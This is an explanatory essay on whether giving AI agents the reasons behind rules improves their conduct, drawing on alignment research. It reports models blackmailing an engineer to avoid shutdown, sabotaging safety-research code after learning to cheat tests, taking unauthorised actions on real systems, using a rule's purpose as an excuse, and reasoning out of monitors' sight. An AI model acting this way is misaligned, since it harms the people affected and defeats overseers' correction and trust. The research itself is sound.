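A sender could leave out why tin was scarce as long as it knew which decision the factory faced. An overseer of AI agents often can't know which decisions they will face, because agents meet situations that nobody planned for. Stating a reason can then save a lot of communication. Suppose an agent's situation depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, and the overseer wants it either to act or to ask first in each of the roughly one million possible situations. A complete list of rules takes about a million bits. But if the agent knows 1,024 possible purposes and can work out what each one requires in every situation, naming the right purpose takes only 10 bits.

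How much communication the overseer saves depends on the background it shares with the agent. If the agent misjudges what the purpose requires in 1 percent of situations, and its mistakes follow no pattern, correcting them all takes about 85,000 more bits. An agent that doesn't understand the purpose at all needs the complete list.

Models trained on human writing probably share much of this background but may not act on it, so only experiments can show whether telling them the reasons improves their behaviour.

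### The same choices, with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model from Anthropic, from pursuing goals unethically. In fictional tests, the model worked as an agent with a strong goal and had an unethical option for achieving it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. It took the unethical option 22 percent of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes.

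The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the agent never took the unethical option. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. The agent also behaved well in these transcripts, but it more often discussed its ethics and values instead of ignoring the unethical option. Training on the best set of these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

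| Training examples | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The choices were good in both sets of transcripts, so they can't explain the difference between 15 and 3 percent. One likely explanation is that a good choice fits many rules. An agent that doesn't blackmail an engineer may be avoiding blackmail specifically, ignoring anything unrelated to its task, or acting on a general commitment to honesty. Training a model on the choice alone doesn't show it which of these rules to learn.

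In the advice examples, the AI advises a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The AI itself faces no dilemma. These examples were much less like the tests, but they worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas similar to those in the tests.

In the last step of preparing these examples of advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the model still chose the unethical option 19 percent of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the rewriting improved the reasons, the recommendations or both.

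Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice got the best overall result of the models they compared. An overseer who trains directly on a test can therefore make it useless as a warning without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an example. Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

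### Documents, stories and unused tools

Models can also learn reasons from ordinary text. Kutasov and colleagues had AI models write documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then trained models on them before teaching them to hold conversations. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The constitution doesn't mention the test scenarios, and the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories described difficult but ordinary conversations, with narration that explained how the AI reached its decisions.

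Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same content rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to picking up facts from documents, but may learn from a conversation that the assistant makes things up when users ask about its values.

What the models learned lasted through further training with rewards. But they didn't fully adopt the views they had learned. They gave different answers depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or asked "what do you think", and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

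More varied training data also helped, even without added reasons. Much of Anthropic's existing safety training consisted of conversations where a user makes a harmful request. When the researchers added descriptions of tools the model never needed and varied the background instructions more, the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster. So some of the benefit of advice, documents and stories may come from making the training data more diverse.

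Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which also found that the most obvious training data fixed little beyond the test. The experiments with better data mostly used two older kinds of Claude model and a limited set of tests, so they don't prove that explaining reasons reliably solves the problem Lindsey describes.

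Training on tests sometimes improves behavior beyond those tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten problems, such as deception and flattery, by improving scores on several safety tests at once. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several tests may have made narrow fixes less likely.

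### Teaching the text of a policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an earlier way of telling a model more than which answers are good. Developers had long used written safety policies to label answers, but they trained models only on the labels. A model then had to reconstruct the policy from examples. OpenAI instead taught its o-series models the policy itself:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
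2. Show it a request together with the relevant part of the policy, and have it reason about the policy before it answers.
3. Remove the policy from the prompt, and train the model on the reasoning and the answer. It learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. Continue training with rewards from a second model that can read the policy.

The method does not need people to write or label answers. In OpenAI's tests, o1, which was trained this way, was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. It also refused fewer harmless requests. In one example, a user asked in an encoded message for a way to hide payments from the police and told the model not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the request, recognised the trick, compared the request with the policy and refused.

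We would expect a model that understands where the policy draws the line to make fewer mistakes in both directions, whereas a model that had only become more cautious would also refuse more harmless requests. But o1 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the policy. A policy may also state what the model should refuse without explaining why.

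Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) later found, in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, that learning to reason about a policy doesn't remove what a model learned before. They used seven reasoning models as teachers for six other models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. The researchers then had the students answer each harmful request eight times. In many cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe.

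Unsafe answers also left a student's internal state closer to that of the same model before its safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore always chose, from the eight answers, the one that left the student's internal state furthest from the original model's. This lowered the share of successful attacks by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three safety tests. It also lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests by about 8 and 11 percent.

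These results fit Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of what went wrong with Claude Sonnet 4. They think that when a model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on its original training, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. In one of their tests, Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The quality of the explanations matters too. When the smallest teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote the explanations, the 14-billion-parameter student's scores on general tests fell by about half. Larger teachers lowered these scores less, but they didn't always produce safer students.

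### One reward with two descriptions

Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards encourage cheating. But how the overseer describes the cheating can change what else the model learns.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by making the program exit before any test could fail. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

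The researchers then repeated the training with the same rewards but added a line to the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75 to 90 percent lower.

Like the price in Lucas's model, a reward for cheating has more than one possible cause. The overseer may want the model to pass the tests by any means, or may have failed to notice the cheating. In the first case the model is following instructions, but in the second it is learning to get rewarded for something the overseer would object to, which may make other objectionable behaviour more likely. The added line told the model which case applied.

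In separate experiments with this technique, known as inoculation prompting, Anthropic found it hard to choose a good prompt in advance. Prompts that bring out a behaviour more strongly tend to limit its spread better, but the relationship is noisy. Longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

The technique can also work in reverse. Kutasov and colleagues placed an instruction to stop at nothing before examples of very good behaviour, and this reduced misbehaviour more than the examples alone did. The model may have learned to behave well even under pressure to behave badly.

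The false description is still harmful in use, because an overseer who permits cheating during training has a model that cheats on those tasks. The overseer has to stop the cheating in some other way before relying on the model's work.

### Comments instead of scores

An overseer can also explain what was wrong with a particular answer. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one comment that calls an answer correct but redundant, and another that calls a different answer compact but full of typos. Both comments might be converted to a score of 0.8, even though the answers need different corrections.

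Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out how much such detail can help. In their model, an agent never sees its reward and learns only from comments. They prove that it can still learn to choose well under three assumptions:

- for any description of the problem, the agent can work out how good each action would be;
- the agent can tell whether a description is consistent with a comment;
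- on average, no other description fits the comments better than the true one.

One of their examples is a calculation with L steps (say, five) and S options at each step (say, ten), only one of which is right.

| Feedback after each attempt | How the difficulty grows | Most attempts needed in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether all steps are right | Sᴸ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 46 |
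| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 6 |
| All the right steps | Constant | 2 |

If the agent learns only whether the whole calculation is right, it may have to try every combination. If it learns which step went wrong first, it can keep the earlier steps and change only that one, so it fails at most nine times per step. If it is also told what the correct step is, it fails at most once per step.

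The improvement comes from the information in the feedback, not from its being in words. The overseer could identify the first wrong step with a single digit, and a long comment with no usable information would teach the agent nothing. The result therefore supports more specific feedback in general. A reason for a correction would add something only if it helped the agent with other steps or other problems. The example leaves out this possibility because each step's right option is independent of the rest.

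Luo and colleagues trained a model on requests, each paired with an answer and the comment that answer had received, so that it learned to produce an answer that fits a given comment. They then asked it for answers that would earn a favourable comment, such as one praising code as correct, efficient and compact. The model could learn from mixed comments by combining qualities praised in different answers, much as an image generator that has seen bananas and surfers can draw a banana surfing. They then collected new comments on the model's own answers and repeated the training. This matched or beat strong methods that use scores, including GRPO, so a developer doesn't have to turn comments into numbers.

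*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses comments on problems where GRPO can't improve a model because every attempt fails. A second model comments on each step and identifies the first mistake. The original model then tries again from that step with the comment in view, and also from each earlier step. Only a correct final answer earns a reward. If a comment is wrong and every new attempt fails, the model learns nothing from it, so a bad comment does little damage.

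The method beat both training on final answers and an earlier method that converts a second model's comments into scores for each step. It also let the model learn from problems it had never solved. The retries took up only one thirteenth of the training schedule. But restarting from a partly correct solution makes a problem easier even without a comment, so some of the benefit may come from the partial solution.

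In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) find that more detailed instructions help only if the agent can translate them into actions. They identify the quality of feedback as the main bottleneck when a model criticises its own work. A model can't point out a missing fact that it doesn't know, and criticism from a second model helps less if both have the same blind spots.

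### What a lead agent tells its subagents

AI agents now give instructions to other AI agents and, like people, can explain too little. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes a lead agent that divides a research question among subagents that search at the same time. At first, the lead agent sent short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, a format for its report, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

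Even if all three subagents had understood why the user was asking (goal information), they might still have chosen the same obvious search. They needed to know how the lead agent had divided the work (local knowledge).

Cognition, which makes a programming agent, went further in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025). It argued that agents should share their full history, not just selected messages, because every action contains unstated decisions. In its example, two subagents build parts of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background in the style of Super Mario and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it, though each part could be a sensible reading of the instructions. Cognition recommended a single agent for such work, which agrees with the earlier inference that an overseer should give closely dependent tasks to one agent.

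Sharing full histories uses many tokens. If ten agents each write 10,000 tokens and read everything the others write, they read 900,000 tokens in total, whereas ten briefings of 200 tokens come to 2,000. Tayal and colleagues report that designs in which every agent reads everything use so many tokens that researchers are looking for sparser ones. They also report that debates among several agents don't consistently beat simpler single-agent methods.

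Anthropic and Cognition both drew on their experience building products, and neither ran a controlled test of instructions with and without reasons. Their examples are good evidence for telling subagents about decisions that affect their work, but provide much less evidence about whether subagents also benefit from knowing why the lead agent made those decisions.

The right level of detail also depends on the receiver. Tayal and colleagues point out that an instruction to a robot can be "make coffee", "go to the kitchen" or "close the gripper". "Make coffee" is the shortest way to convey the goal to a robot that knows how to make it, but is useless to a robot that can only move its arm.

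### Reasons as excuses

An agent that knows the reason for a rule can also decide that the reason doesn't apply. Suppose a purchasing agent must ask for approval before spending more than 1,000 dollars, because large mistakes are hard to undo. The overseer explains this and lets the agent make exceptions for goods it can return. Of 200 purchases at 1,500 dollars each, 20 are returnable, and the agent correctly classifies 95 percent of the returnable purchases and 95 percent of the rest. It therefore makes 19 correct exceptions and 9 wrong ones. If each correct exception saves 100 dollars in delay and each wrong one loses the whole price, the exceptions save 1,900 dollars and cost 13,500.

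The agent in this example makes honest mistakes, but an agent under pressure to finish its task may do worse because it has a motive to find exceptions. In the blackmail tests, Claude used its stated goal of serving American interests as an excuse. In one transcript, it acknowledged that using an affair as leverage could count as blackmail, then argued that its shutdown would permanently end its ability to serve those interests. After training on advice, it considered the same goal and concluded that the goal didn't justify just any means.

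Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two alignment problems behind incidents in which Claude models acted without authorisation on real computer systems during security tests. These were motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic doesn't trace either problem to explanations of rules. One inference from these incidents, though, is that a model could also use a rule's stated purpose to justify a conclusion it already favours.

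A fixed limit is also easier to check. The overseer can compare each purchase with 1,000 dollars, but to judge an exception it has to reconstruct what the agent knew about returning the goods. Kutasov and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they selected training examples. Selecting transcripts by a model's score for overall answer quality worked even worse than checking directly whether the agent had taken the unethical option. They believe the judging model had a poor sense of what good behaviour looks like in such dilemmas.

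Reading an agent's reasoning helps only if the agent writes down what influenced it, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model trained on good explanations might also learn to write them without acting on them. The dilemma tests partly guard against this because they measure what the model does.

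An overseer can explain a rule without letting the agent decide when to break it. In the dilemma experiments, the extra instruction that worked best was to argue openly against any rule the model finds unjust, but leave the final decision to people. The purchasing agent could likewise explain why it thinks an item is returnable and still wait for approval. Over 200 such requests, the overseer gives up at most 2,000 dollars in savings from the 20 returnable purchases and avoids the 13,500 dollars in losses.
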